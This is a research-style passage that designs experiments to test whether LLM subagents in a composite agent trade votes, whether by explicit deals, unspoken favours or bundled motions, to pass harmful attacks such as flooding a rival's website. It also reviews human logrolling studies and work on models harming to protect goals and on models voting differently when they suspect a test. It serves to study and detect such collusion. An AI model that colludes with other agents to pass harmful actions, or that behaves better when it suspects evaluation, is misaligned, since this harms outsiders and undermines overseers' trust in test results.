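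An aversion to harm has the opposite effect. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choices between losing a goal and doing something harmful to keep it. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was more severe. These two effects were additive and accounted for over half the variation in held-out choices. An experimenter can test for this aversion by attaching the payoffs in Table B to harmless actions, such as renaming a server. If security votes for the harmless version of B1 but against the attack, it understands the payoffs, but the harm outweighs them.

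The format of the ballot can shift this balance too. Adding a fictional setting made Qwen more likely to refuse, but it made harmful choices more often when it answered through a software command instead of free text. The private ballot should therefore use the same background and reply format as the main runs. Jaipersaud and Creager found that rates of harm were low in their most realistic simulations mostly because the model never settled the conflict in some runs. An experimenter should therefore record abstentions and unfinished answers separately from "no" votes.

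Small changes in wording can have large effects on votes. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to choose between option A, which is always safe, and option B, which kills everyone who chooses it if fewer than half of people do so. When the prompt began with the reader's own survival, the models chose B in 4.3% of calls. When it emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B, they chose it in 68.8%. The consequences were the same in both versions, except that the second didn't cover an exact tie. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%. Wang and Zhang argue that isolation makes models more sensitive to wording, but they didn't test interacting groups for comparison. If they are right, subagents' votes could change between private and group settings without any trading.

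A model may also vote differently if it suspects a test. The characters in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) often said they were being evaluated, and the one that said so most had instructions that made it wary of exploitation. Their suspicions grew over a long session. Each character answered each item only once, so the pattern is only suggestive, but a security subagent might have similarly wary instructions. Fresh sessions would stop suspicion from building up, and the experimenter could compare how often each subagent mentions a test in private and in the group. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness as only a lower bound, so those counts would miss some cases. A short ballot about a single attack may look more like a test than a long discussion does. If that makes the security subagent behave better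 in private, its extra yes votes in the group will look like trades.

### Screening models before the main runs

A screening test for candidate models consists of simple votes with obvious answers. Each model could play all three subagents and vote on harmless actions that carry the gains and losses from the tables, with some of the values rescaled. Ali required at least 23 correct decisions out of 24, including a "no" to all six offers in which the model's vote would decide the outcome and its side would lose from the action. Ali dropped a smaller model that scored 22.

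The experimenter should set the pass mark in advance and never drop a model for how it behaves in the group, since choosing models by their group behavior would select for the result. Screening also limits what the main runs can show, because models that follow their payoffs closely may be better than others at finding profitable swaps. A high rate of trading among them wouldn't show how often trading occurs in composite agents generally. If the screen used attacks instead of harmless actions, it would also remove the models that refuse to harm outsiders, and the remaining models would make composite agents look more aggressive than they are. A sensible compromise is to report how many models failed and run some of them anyway, using their private votes as the baseline.

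### Delegates and trustees

A model that passes the screen may still vote differently when the experimenter rewords its mandate. The prompt could tell the security subagent to vote as the company's security staff would, or to use its own judgement about what serves them best in the long run. Political theorists call the first kind of representative a delegate and the second a trustee.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared these roles using 100 fictional American voters whose biographies GPT-4o had written. The voters faced ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccination for school. Each policy also had a version that took the opposite position. Four models first gave their default vote on each policy, with no voter in the prompt. As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter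 would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for the voter, from 0 to 100, over shorter and longer periods. A formula then turned the scores into a vote. In the simpler version, each outcome was worth

U = α × short-term score + (1 - α) × long-term score,

and the vote went to the outcome with the higher U.

On the contested policies, trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the model's default more often than delegate votes did:

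| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The models' defaults leaned liberal, and the change was largest for Republican voters. Their votes matched the default 19% of the time under the delegate prompts and nearly 62% under the trustee prompts, while the match for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. On policies where experts agree, the share of Republican votes matching the experts' position also rose, from 68% to 87%. The trustee prompts can therefore add knowledge as well as bias, but in both cases the model's own view partly replaces the voter's.

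These numbers don't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the delegate votes came straight from the model and the trustee votes came from a formula. The scores were also sometimes unstable. For example, GPT-4o mini's trustee votes favoured both raising tariffs (97% of the time) and keeping them low (100%). Since the voters were fictional, nobody could check which votes served them better.

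For the hosting company, a broad instruction to protect security's interests could let the model vote on its own opinion of cyberattacks. The experimenter should use the same instruction in private and in the group, and also run some private ballots with the objective removed. If security votes the same way with and without its objective, its vote isn't evidence that it is following the objective.

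### Objectives from prompts and from training

Lu and colleagues tried both prompting and fine-tuning to give GPT-4o a self-interested objective. With a system prompt that described it as self-interested, the model still cooperated often, and its choices did not respond properly to the payoffs. The prompt gave no formula for self-interest, so a subagent with an exact payoff table might do better. They then fine-tuned the model on 400 examples, each with a set of payoffs, worked reasoning and the best choice for a self-interested player. The fine-tuned model never cooperated as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma.

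The training was less successful in other cases. As the first player, the model always cooperated, even when its predictions implied that defecting would earn more. With one set of payoffs, the expected return based on those predictions was about 28 points for cooperating and 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of their examples had rewarded cooperation by the first player. In a trust game, which was not part of the training, the model returned money 55% of the time, although it would have earned more by keeping it. Training can therefore teach a model a habit that fits the examples but not the objective behind them.

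GPT-4o is also an old model, and its results may not hold for newer ones. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models, acted almost entirely in their own interest in the same games without fine-tuning.

Prompts are better for a first experiment because one model can play sales, security and finance in turn, which lets the experimenter separate the effect of an objective from the quirks of a particular model. Trained objectives would be a useful follow-up because subagents may stick to them more consistently when other subagents argue against them. But a subagent trained on single votes might learn to reject every action with a negative payoff. It would then pass every private ballot but refuse the swap of A1 for A3, even though the swap would earn it 2 points. To keep the training from deciding whether the subagent trades, the examples should include choices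 between whole packages, where accepting a loss on one part sometimes gives the higher total payoff.

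## Testing for explicit deals

After collecting the private ballots, the experimenter can let the subagents bargain and see whether more attacks pass. An explicit deal requires a way to make an offer and some reason to expect the other side to keep its promise. The experimenter should add these two conditions separately.

Each pair of subagents in Table A can swap votes on two of the six attacks. In every condition, the experimenter puts one such pair of attacks to the vote at a time, all three subagents vote on both attacks at once, and nobody learns any result until the run ends. Hiding the results prevents a subagent from rewarding or punishing an earlier vote. The conditions differ only in what happens before each vote:

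- No talk: the subagents read the table and vote.
- Public talk: all three can first write to a shared channel.
- Private talk: only the two subagents that could gain from a swap can write, and the third sees nothing.
- Binding swaps: the same two subagents talk privately and can also sign an agreement, and the software then casts both promised votes.

Each condition makes one change to the one before it. Public talk adds conversation, private talk excludes the subagent that would lose from the deal, and binding swaps add enforcement. Talking also gives the subagents more text to read before they vote. An extra condition in which they discuss something irrelevant, such as what to call the office printers, would show whether the added text alone changes their votes.

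### Why a promise is weak

Suppose sales and security promise to vote for each other's attacks, A1 and A3. Each gains 5 if its own attack passes and loses 3 if the other's does. Finance votes against both attacks. The payoffs, with security's first, are:

| | Sales votes for A3 | Sales votes against A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Security votes for A1 | 2 and 2 | -3 and 5 |
| Security votes against A1 | 5 and -3 | 0 and 0 |

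Security scores 3 more by voting against A1, whatever sales does. The run ends soon afterwards, so sales can't punish it. A subagent that cares only about its score will therefore promise its vote and then break its promise. Sales can predict this and has the same incentive, so neither attack passes. Voting in turn wouldn't help, because the second voter would already have the support it wanted and would still score 3 more by breaking its promise.

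If no attacks pass in the talk conditions, the subagents may still have wanted to trade but not trusted each other. The binding condition tests whether they want to trade, and comparing it with private talk shows how much depends on trust.

Each attack in Table A is one vote short, so if all the other votes are sincere, the number of attacks that pass equals the number of promises kept. For example, if all three pairs made deals and the subagents kept 90% of their promises, an average of 5.4 attacks would pass. When only one of a pair's two attacks passes, one partner may have kept the deal and the other broken it, so the experimenter should log promises separately from votes.

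Keeping a promise takes a smaller sacrifice in Table B, where each partner gives up only 1 by voting against the attack that would hurt the other. A model that keeps promises only when the sacrifice is small could therefore prevent attacks in Table B without adding any in Table A. An experimenter who saw only the attack totals might wrongly conclude that talking makes composite agents more peaceful.

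### Majority rule and unanimity

Requiring unanimity should stop every attack in Table A, even with enforced swaps, because the third subagent would lose 6 from each and can block both. The predicted numbers of attacks are:

| Condition | Table A, majority | Table A, unanimity | Table B, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Public talk | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Private talk | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Binding swaps | 6 | 0 | 0 |

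These predictions assume that every subagent maximises its own score and expects the others to do the same. If the subagents always kept their promises, private talk would have the same results as binding swaps. The results of public talk would be harder to predict, because the subagent that stands to lose 12 could read the offer and argue against it, or all three could agree to drop the attacks.

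If attacks pass in Table A under unanimity, at least one subagent has voted for a loss that no swap makes up for. That would suggest compliance, generosity or a mistake, and the same causes may then explain some of the attacks that pass under majority rule.

The agreement form is also a hint that the experimenter expects trades. Charroin and Vanberg left binding agreements out of their experiment partly because they worried that enforcement would make its purpose too obvious. With language models, the experimenter can check for this effect by offering the same form in the control game, where every swap leaves both partners worse off by 1. If the subagents sign as often there as in Table A, the form is probably prompting the deals.

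### Enforced trades between people

Casella and Palfrey tested enforced trading in a laboratory with 85 students in committees of five. Each member started with one ballot on each of two or three proposals and could see everyone's payoffs. Members could not chat, but they could post offers on a screen, such as a ballot on proposal A in return for one on proposal B, and any other member could accept. The member who posted the offer then saw what the outcome would be if voting took place immediately, and could still refuse the trade. After two or three minutes of trading, with extra time if trades came late, the computer cast each ballot the way its holder preferred, so nobody could break a deal.

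In their two-proposal game, a positive number is what a voter earned if the proposal passed, and a negative number is what the voter earned, as a positive amount, if it failed:

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | -29 | -29 | 12 | -12 |
| B | 12 | -12 | -49 | 29 | 49 |

Without trading, A fails and B passes, both by three votes to two. If voter 1 gives voter 3 a ballot on B in return for one on A, both results flip. Voter 1 then earns 49 instead of 12, and voter 3 earns 49 instead of 29. This trade is pivotal, meaning that both traders would be strictly better off if the vote were held right after it. But voters 2 and 4 are now worse off, and they can restore the original results by trading ballots themselves. After that, no pair can make another trade that benefits both, so the allocation of ballots is stable.

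By the end of trading, 76% of allocations were stable in this game and 64% in each of the two games with three proposals. Committees can reach stability by accident, because once one side has a spare vote, no single ballot can change the result. Casella and Palfrey therefore simulated random trading for comparison, and the students came closer to stability than the simulations. In 29 cases, the theory also predicted whether members with a given set of payoffs would end up with more or fewer ballots on a proposal than they started with. The average moved in the predicted direction in all 29.

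The individual trades fitted the theory much less closely. Only 17% were pivotal in the two-proposal game, and 26% and 18% in the others, though this is still far more than the 1% to 3% random trading would produce. In every game, more than 40% of trades changed neither trader's payoff, because the ballots went to a side that was already winning or would still lose.

Part of the explanation is that members collected ballots on the proposals they cared about most, whether or not an extra ballot changed the result. Casella and Palfrey estimated that this tendency accounted for 34% to 41% of trades across the three games, while 40% to 50% looked random. They suspect that members were protecting themselves against later trades. Two patterns support this over simple confusion. Members usually stopped trading when no pair could gain immediately, even though many could still have collected more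 ballots on their favourite proposals. They also refused about a third of the accepted offers at the confirmation stage, which someone who only wanted more ballots on a favourite proposal would have had no reason to do.

But the students don't seem to have planned far ahead. Fewer than one trade in ten led to a final outcome that both traders preferred to the one they would have had at the time of their trade. The most common final outcome in all three games was the one that would have occurred without trading, partly because spare votes made results harder to overturn. In the 2021 published version, Casella and Palfrey report that the theory predicts final allocations better than it predicts the details of individual trades.

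Swaps between subagents may also leave the results unchanged, so the experimenter has to check each one. The schedule for Table A should reduce protective trading, because both attacks go to a vote as soon as the pair has finished. Protective trading may be more common in the five-subagent game if that game allows continuous trading.

### Unenforced deals between people

Charroin and Vanberg's experiment is closer to the public-talk condition. They recruited 144 participants at Heidelberg University and put them in groups of three that voted on three projects. Half the participants used majority rule and half unanimity. Each group had three minutes and an open chat, and the instructions did not mention trading votes. Everyone could see how the others intended to vote, but participants could change their votes until they confirmed them. The groups changed after every round, which limited the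 value of a good reputation.

In the experiment, a vote counted as part of a deal only if it went against the voter's interests on that project, was pivotal and belonged to an exchange that benefited the traders. Under majority rule, participants voted yes on 34% of the projects that would lose them points. Under unanimity this rose to 50%, because no project had everyone's support at the start and passing one required a concession. Counting these votes is a poor way to measure harm, because they were more common under unanimity, where no predicted deal made anyone worse off.

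Some of the deals that the theory predicted did form:

| Rule | Predicted deals | Share that formed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Pass two projects that would have failed | 36% |
| Majority | Pass one project and block another | 28% |
| Majority | Raise the group's total payoff | about 45% |
| Majority | Lower the group's total payoff | 22% |
| Unanimity | Involve two voters | 74% |
| Unanimity | Involve three voters | 55% |
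| Unanimity | Cover two projects | 67% |
| Unanimity | Cover three projects | 23% |

The first row of Table A is the closest to a swap. The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, but under unanimity the more complicated deals were clearly less common.

Participants made about half as many deals when the harm to the third member exceeded the traders' gains. Charroin and Vanberg suggest that people may be reluctant to impose such losses. However, the deals that raised the group's total offered the two traders a combined 15 to 21 points, while those that lowered it offered 6 to 15. When a regression included both the traders' gain and the change in the group's total, only the traders' gain had a clear effect. Participants may have avoided the deals that lowered the total mainly because those deals offered the traders less.

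A similar doubt applies to the results for individual projects. Under majority rule, 77% of the projects with a positive total payoff passed, close to the 81% the theory predicted. Only 36% of those with a negative total passed, compared with a predicted 67%. Either a reluctance to harm others or a lack of interest in small gains could explain this shortfall.

A modified Table A can separate these explanations for language models. If the experimenter changes every -6 to -12, the two traders still gain 2 each from a swap, but the third subagent loses 24 instead of 12. Subagents that care only about their own scores should make as many deals as before, so fewer deals would be evidence that the traders also care about the third subagent's loss.

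The experiment with people also did not test private chat. Its chat was public, so the participant who stood to lose from a deal could read the offer and object. Harmful deals might be more common when chat is private, and an experiment comparing private with public chat would show whether this is true of subagents.

Only about 8% of the deals under majority rule, and 4% under unanimity, formed without any chat. From the first round, participants often proposed explicit trades without needing encouragement or practice, for example by offering to vote no on one project if another member voted yes on a different one.

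Participants also broke their promises. In one game under the unanimity rule, two participants each had to vote against their own interests on one project for both projects to pass. One did so 67% of the time and the other 58%, but they both did so in the same round only half the time. Charroin and Vanberg infer that some waited for a partner to confirm and then changed their own vote. Participants complained about betrayal in the chat, and many changed their votes in the final seconds, though some of them may have honestly reconsidered.

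Even so, the deals that formed show that some people keep promises when they would gain by breaking them. A prediction of zero attacks under public talk is probably too low for people and may be too low for language models too.

In the experiment with subagents, sealed and simultaneous votes would prevent either partner from waiting to see how the other votes. A separate version could use visible votes to test whether a model exploits them.

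### When talk and enforcement change together

In *Vote trading*, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980) compared unenforced talk with binding commitments. They ran 18 trials with binding commitments to test the paradox Riker and Brams described. In nine, the group first traded its way to an outcome that wasn't Pareto optimal, and five of those groups later moved to one that was. Without binding commitments, McKelvey and Ordeshook found little sign of the paradox, and six of seven trials of a three-person game ended in what they called "equitable" outcomes.

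These results suggest that enforcement can lock a group into bad trades. But Charroin and Vanberg describe a design in which the groups without binding commitments could talk freely, while the others traded through a ballot system. The conversation may have led to the better outcomes by helping people find an agreement that suited everyone. The proposed conditions avoid this problem by giving the subagents the same private channel with and without enforcement.

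Whether people decide on proposals separately or as a package can also matter. *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, a 1979 conference paper by McKelvey and Ordeshook, describes groups of five people deciding on five bills. Any majority could sign a card that settled some of the bills for good. One combination of passed and failed bills could beat any other in a majority vote, but only two of seven groups chose it. McKelvey and Ordeshook then presented the same game as a single choice from a list of 26 complete combinations, leaving out six unlikely ones. All seven new groups chose the majority-preferred combination.

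They concluded that separate bills had tempted people into deals between pairs and drawn attention away from the overall result. But in another game with complete packages and different preferences, only 18 of 30 groups chose the majority's favourite, and many groups settled on a rival package that was hard to dislodge. So voting on complete packages can prevent harmful pairwise deals, but it isn't reliable.

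The five-subagent game allows the same comparison because a majority prefers passing no attacks to each of the seven other combinations of F1, F2 and F3. F2 and F3 should pass if the subagents vote on each attack separately after binding swaps, but no attacks should pass if they choose one complete package. Table A doesn't work for this test because a majority prefers each pair's deal to passing nothing.

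### What carries over to language models

The arithmetic of the games is the same for people and language models, but how often people traded or kept their promises is much weaker evidence of what a model will do.

Promise-keeping may vary as widely between models as cooperation did in Lu and colleagues' games. A model as cooperative as GPT-4o might pass almost as many attacks through private talk as through binding swaps, while a model as self-interested as o3-mini might pass almost none through private talk. To measure promise-keeping, the experimenter can tell security that sales has already cast an irreversible vote for A3, then ask security to vote on A1. In half of the runs, security would first promise its vote. If it votes yes more often after promising, the promise has an effect. If it votes yes just as often without a promise, it is returning a favour or being generous, and no explicit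 deal is needed.

The experimenter also has to measure reluctance to cause harm again, separately for harm to other subagents and harm to outsiders. In the experiments with people, the losses fell on another member of the group, and the projects were only letters on a screen. In the hosting company, each trade also leads to an attack on an outsider. A model might let finance lose 12 points but refuse to flood a rival's website with traffic. Changing -6 to -12 tests its concern for the other subagent. To test its concern for outsiders, the experimenter can reuse the harmless actions from the private ballots and see whether subagents use binding swaps to pass those but not the attacks.

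People may have missed complicated deals because they had only a few minutes to find them. Before the talking starts, the experimenter can ask a separate copy of each subagent to list the swaps that would benefit both partners. If the copy can't find the swap of A1 for A3, the subagent's failure to make that swap is weak evidence that it was unwilling. The experimenter must keep the copies' answers out of the main run, since they would give the subagents a ready-made plan.

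Model copies also differ from Charroin and Vanberg's participants in what they remember. The participants changed partners but remembered earlier betrayals, and their chat suggests that trust declined over the 18 rounds. A fresh copy of a model starts each run with no such history, so it may trust a promise more readily than a subagent in a working system that has kept months of messages. The experimenter could give the copies a short record of another subagent breaking a promise in some runs and keeping one in others, then compare how many deals the copies make.

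## Testing for unspoken exchanges of support

Subagents can trade support without ever discussing a deal. Sales could vote for A3 because security had earlier supported A1, security could support A1 in the hope that sales would later vote for A3, or both could vote for a single motion that contains A1 and A3.

To test for unspoken favours, the experimenter reverses the set-up used for explicit deals. The subagents vote on one attack at a time and see how everyone voted before the next vote, but they can't send messages.

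### Returning an earlier favour

A subagent that supports a colleague's attack after receiving help may be returning the favour, or it may be generous to everyone. To tell these apart, the experimenter can make A3 the last vote of the run and let chance decide what sales sees beforehand:

- Security voted for A1, and it passed.
- Security voted against A1, and it failed.
- The software put A1 into effect at random, without a vote.

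Sales loses 3 by voting for A3, and no later vote remains in which security could repay it. If sales votes yes more often when A1 passed with security's support than when it passed by the random draw, it is rewarding the support. Sympathy for security's loss and sales's own gain can't explain the difference, because security has lost 3 and sales has gained 5 in both cases. If sales votes yes equally often in those two cases but less often when A1 failed, it may just be sharing its good luck or making up for security's loss.

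The experimenter has to script security's vote on A1. If security chose freely, the runs in which it voted yes might differ in other ways from the runs in which it voted no. For example, some descriptions of the attacks might make every subagent more willing to approve them.

### Supporting now in the hope of a return

To test whether subagents give support because they expect something back, the experimenter puts A1 to a vote first and records how security votes. The prompt tells every subagent that A3 will come up next. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, sales will vote on A3 as usual. In the other half, the software will cast a "no" for sales. A1, its payoffs and the mention of A3 stay the same, so the runs differ only in whether sales can return the favour. If security supports A1 more often when sales can, the prospect of getting support back is influencing its vote.

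The restriction might itself affect security, perhaps by making the company seem badly run. To check this, the software could fix finance's vote on A3 at "no" in some further runs and leave sales free to vote. Finance would oppose A3 anyway, so this version mentions a similar restriction without preventing sales from returning support.

Early support is risky. If security's vote decides the outcome, security loses 3 for certain by supporting A1, and it gains 5 only if A3 later passes. It therefore benefits on average only if its support raises the chance that A3 passes by more than 3/5, or 60 percentage points. A security subagent that expects sales to be self-interested will vote no, since sales gains nothing by helping in the last vote. The experimenter can make early support more attractive by raising each 5 in Table A to 8, which lowers the threshold to 37.5 points. All three subagents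 would still end up worse off if every attack passed.

### How people trade votes without talking

People often vote for someone else's bill at a loss to themselves, hoping for support in return. Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Reciprocity and resistance to comprehensive reform*, studied vote trading with no way to enforce a deal. Their 219 participants voted in groups of three and could not communicate. Each group voted on three bills in succession under majority rule, and each bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 from each of the others. The experiment ran for 12 periods with new groups in each, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner. If everyone had been selfish, every bill would have failed.

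In some sessions, members could see how each person had voted, while in others they saw only whether the bill had passed. Fischbacher and Schudy measured early support as the share of members who voted for at least one costly bill before their own came up. They measured reward as the share who voted for at least one costly bill after their own had passed. In the sessions where groups went straight to the separate bills, the results were:

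| | Visible votes | Secret votes |
|---|---|---|
| Members who lost from the first bill but supported it | 67% | 35% |
| Members who lost from the second bill but supported it | 40% | 22% |
| Early support | 75% | 41% |
| Reward | 30% | 24% |

Visibility nearly doubled early support but raised reward by only six points. Most members who received help did not help anyone afterwards. Early support still came close to breaking even, because giving a vote lost a member only 2 points and a returned vote gained 6, so a one-in-three chance of return was enough. In another set of sessions, members whose own bill came second lost an average of only 0.08 points by supporting the first bill. In Table A, early support requires a 60% return rate, so a subagent that expects 30% should not give it.

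The secret votes do not measure generosity alone, because members could still see that a bill had passed and might have hoped that its beneficiary would reward the whole group. Only 5% of members voted for somebody else's bill after their own had failed, even though each bill raised the group's total, which is better evidence that generosity was limited. Fischbacher and Schudy caution that some of the members who withheld their votes may have been punishing the others, so the share who cared about the total could be higher.

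A related experiment found even less evidence of gratitude. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, gave pairs of participants a series of proposals that raised their combined payoff but sometimes cost one of them money. Either participant could veto a proposal. Each series lasted at least six periods and then ended at random, but in two of the four versions the participants learned when they had reached the last period. Nobody can expect a later favour then, so a participant who still accepts a loss must have another motive.

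Of 132 participants, 74.2% behaved as if they were strictly selfish and made sacrifices only to encourage their partner to make sacrifices later. Another 19.2% showed some concern for the partner's payoff, and 3.7% took past kindness into account. In the abstract of the 2014 published version, Cabral and colleagues keep the main conclusion but add that past kindness affects behaviour in a subtler way.

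Together, the two experiments suggest that people exchange silent favours mostly because they expect a return. Language models may be different, because subagents running a model as cooperative as GPT-4o was in Lu and colleagues' games could return many favours without planning ahead.

### Visibility, partners and memory

The experimenter can also change the conditions that make a return possible. Generous subagents should vote the same way regardless of these changes, but trading subagents should not:

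| Change | What trading predicts |
|---|---|
| Hide how each subagent voted | Fewer costly votes |
| Give each subagent new partners after every vote | Fewer costly votes |
| Erase the record of past votes | No returned favours, and less early support if the subagents know about the erasure |
| Announce which vote is the last | No votes cast in the hope of a return, though subagents may still return earlier favours |

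Secret ballots are less secret in Table A than in Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment. If A1 passes, sales can infer that security or finance voted for it. Security loses only 3 from A1, while finance loses 6, so sales can guess that security helped. The experimenter can prevent this guess by changing each 6 in Table A to a 3, so that both opponents lose equally. Each pair still gains from a swap, and each subagent still ends with -2 if all six attacks pass. The software should also hide the tally, since a vote of three to nothing would show that everyone had voted for the proposal.

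The experimenter can reshuffle the groups to separate favours between partners from general goodwill. *SODE* (2026) tests cooperation among five agents this way. During a match, an agent sees its history with its current partner, but it never learns who the partner is and can't link that partner to earlier matches. The agents also receive anonymous counts of cooperative and uncooperative choices from earlier episodes. It would be better to leave such counts out of a voting experiment at first, because a subagent could use them to estimate how often strangers return favours.

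Memory is much easier to control in models than in people. The experimenter can remove the record of security's vote on A1 from what sales sees before it votes on A3. Sales should then stop returning the favour. Security's early support should also fall if it is told about the removal beforehand, and stay the same if it isn't. Any early support that remains when security has been told probably doesn't depend on an expected return.

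### How long the exchange can last

The experiments so far allow a favor to be returned only once, but subagents in a working system may vote together indefinitely. Macé and Treibich (2024), in *Repeated Majority Voting*, show that when votes repeat indefinitely, committee members can sustain "intertemporal logrolling", in which they vote against their immediate preferences because the group will benefit over time. Nobody has to propose a deal, because members follow a common norm and all go back to sincere voting if a decision breaks it.

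The earlier version of their paper, *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (2023), gives an example with three members and two kinds of proposal. Some proposals give the members 5, 1 and -3 points, and others give them 5, -1 and -1. Which member gets which payoff is random each time. Sincere majority voting passes only the proposals with two winners. But every proposal gives the members an average of 1 point, so they would all do better in the long run if they passed everything.

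To follow that norm, a member must sometimes accept a loss of 1. Let δ be the weight a member gives to the next decision relative to the current one, and let p be the share of proposals with two winners. Accepting the loss is worthwhile if

-(1 - δ) + δ ≥ δp.

The left side combines the immediate loss with the later average of 1 per decision. The right side is p, the lower average that follows if the norm breaks down. If p is one half, δ must be at least 2/3.

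In an experiment, δ can be the probability that the run continues after each vote. The same method gives a threshold for Table A. Suppose sales and security vote repeatedly, each time on A1 or A3 with equal probability. If they support each other, each gains an average of 1 per vote, but the one helping now loses 3. Helping is worthwhile if -3(1 - δ) + δ ≥ 0, so δ must be at least 75%. Self-interested subagents could sustain the exchange at 90% but not at 50%, so comparing those two conditions would be a useful test.

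Such an exchange between two partners differs from the norm that Macé and Treibich consider best for a committee. Under that norm, as Charroin and Vanberg summarise it, members support a proposal only if it raises the total payoff and they are not strongly opposed to it. Every attack in Table A lowers the total by 4, so members following the norm would reject them all. The norm would also stop the attacks in Table B, because a subagent that gains 1 would have to vote no. By the same calculation, self-interested subagents could sustain that restraint if the probability of the run continuing were at least 43%. Unspoken cooperation can therefore make a composite agent less aggressive.

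The norm makes aggression more likely only when attacks benefit the subagents overall. In the version of Table A with gains of 10, each attack raises the total by 1, and self-interested subagents could sustain a norm of passing every attack if the run continued at least 90% of the time. Finding more attacks in this version than in the original would not by itself show that pairs are trading favours.

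The model also complicates the test with secret ballots, because its members respond to past decisions regardless of who voted for them. Hiding individual votes would therefore not break the norm if the results stayed public. If members are patient enough, every proposal that passes can pass unanimously, even when some members lose from it, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence that every subagent wanted the attack.

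### When the last vote is known

If everyone knows which vote is the last, a self-interested subagent has no reason to do a favour in that vote. The others can predict this, so they have no reason to do one in the vote before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first vote. Economists call this backward induction. People and many language models don't follow it strictly.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on various games, including a prisoner's dilemma announced to last ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still did so 56.9% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round 9, then dropped to zero. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Affonso puts the human cooperation rate in the last round between 10% and 20%.

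If a subagent running Gemini 3 Pro stopped voting against its own interest in an announced last round, that would be consistent with trading votes for future favours. If one running Opus continued, it might be generous, or it might not have considered that the game was ending. Affonso notes that the data can't rule out this second explanation. It is therefore more useful to compare a model's votes in the last round with its votes when the software prevents others from returning favours. Comparing different models would mix the effect of trading with differences in their general willingness to cooperate.

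Models can also react in opposite ways to a shorter expected future. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments with different chances of ending after each round. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less willing to resume cooperation, and at 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving and, at 75%, always cooperated. Averaging their results could show almost no effect, though each reacted strongly.

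The prompt has to state the game's horizon clearly, because leaving it out creates a different game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) separates two versions of a repeated game, one where the prompt gives the probability of another round and one where it gives a fixed number of rounds. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds but saw only the current round's number, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. The first version of the paper scored them against the prediction for a known last round. A correction withdrew that benchmark because models that don't know when a game will end can reasonably keep cooperating.

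### Packages that already contain the exchange

Bundling works without memory, trust or later votes. A motion containing both A1 and A3 is worth 2 to sales, 2 to security and -12 to finance, so it passes by two votes to one without any subagent voting against its own interest.

Private ballots on the separate attacks reveal the exchange. The payoffs predict these votes:

| Motion | Sales | Security | Finance | Result |
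|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 alone | Yes | No | No | Fails |
| A3 alone | No | Yes | No | Fails |
| A1 and A3 together | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |

If the copies vote this way in private, the package has combined two attacks, each opposed by a majority, into one motion that a majority supports. The experimenter should also ask security about A1 twice, once assuming that A3 has passed and once assuming that it has failed. Security should vote no both times. If it votes yes when A3 has passed, it may think the attacks work better together, even though the payoffs are additive. The package might then pass for that reason, without any concession by security.

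The private ballots don't show whether any subagent intended the exchange. Sales and security could have accepted a package that somebody else assembled for an unrelated reason. The experimenter should therefore record who drafted each motion and compare the packages subagents draft with packages the software assembles at random.

Table A makes intent fairly easy to detect. Suppose sales can add any one of the other five attacks to A1. Only adding A3 produces a package that benefits two subagents. If sales added A2, for example, it would gain 10 but each of the others would lose 9, so the package would fail. If sales chose at random, it would pick A3 a fifth of the time. If it picks A3 much more often, it is probably looking for a partner. In the control game with gains of 2, no pair of attacks benefits two subagents, so a sales subagent that still favours A3 must have some other reason.

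A package of bills can also help everyone. In some of Fischbacher and Schudy's sessions, each group could unanimously pass all three bills together before the separate votes, which would give every member 2 points. Each bill would have failed on its own under sincere majority voting, so the package involved an exchange of support.

Many participants blocked the package anyway. Members whose bill came first on the agenda vetoed it 47% of the time when individual votes would be visible later, compared with 25% when votes would be secret. Groups failed to pass it in 64% of cases with visible votes and 48% with secret ones. With visible votes, first members earned about 1.5 points more on average by blocking the package than by accepting it, because others supported their bill in the hope of getting support in return. First members seem to have learned this, since their veto rate rose from about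 20% in the early periods to about 70% in the late ones.

An experimenter could repeat this with the version of Table A that has gains of 10. A package of all six attacks would give each subagent 2, while a single swap would give 7 to each of the two subagents that made it. A subagent might therefore reject the package to trade favours with one colleague at the other's expense. In that case, the prospect of unspoken trading would reduce the number of attacks that pass, so the attack total alone would be misleading.

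### Copies of one model

If sales and security run the same model, they may vote alike without exchanging anything. Security faces the same choice on A1 as sales does on A3, since each would lose 3 so that the other could gain 5. Suppose half of the prompt wordings make the model vote yes when facing that choice and half make it vote no. If both copies get the same wording in each run, A1 and A3 will both pass in half of the runs, compared with a quarter if the votes were independent. The extra matches would look like mutual support, although each copy was only reacting to the wording.

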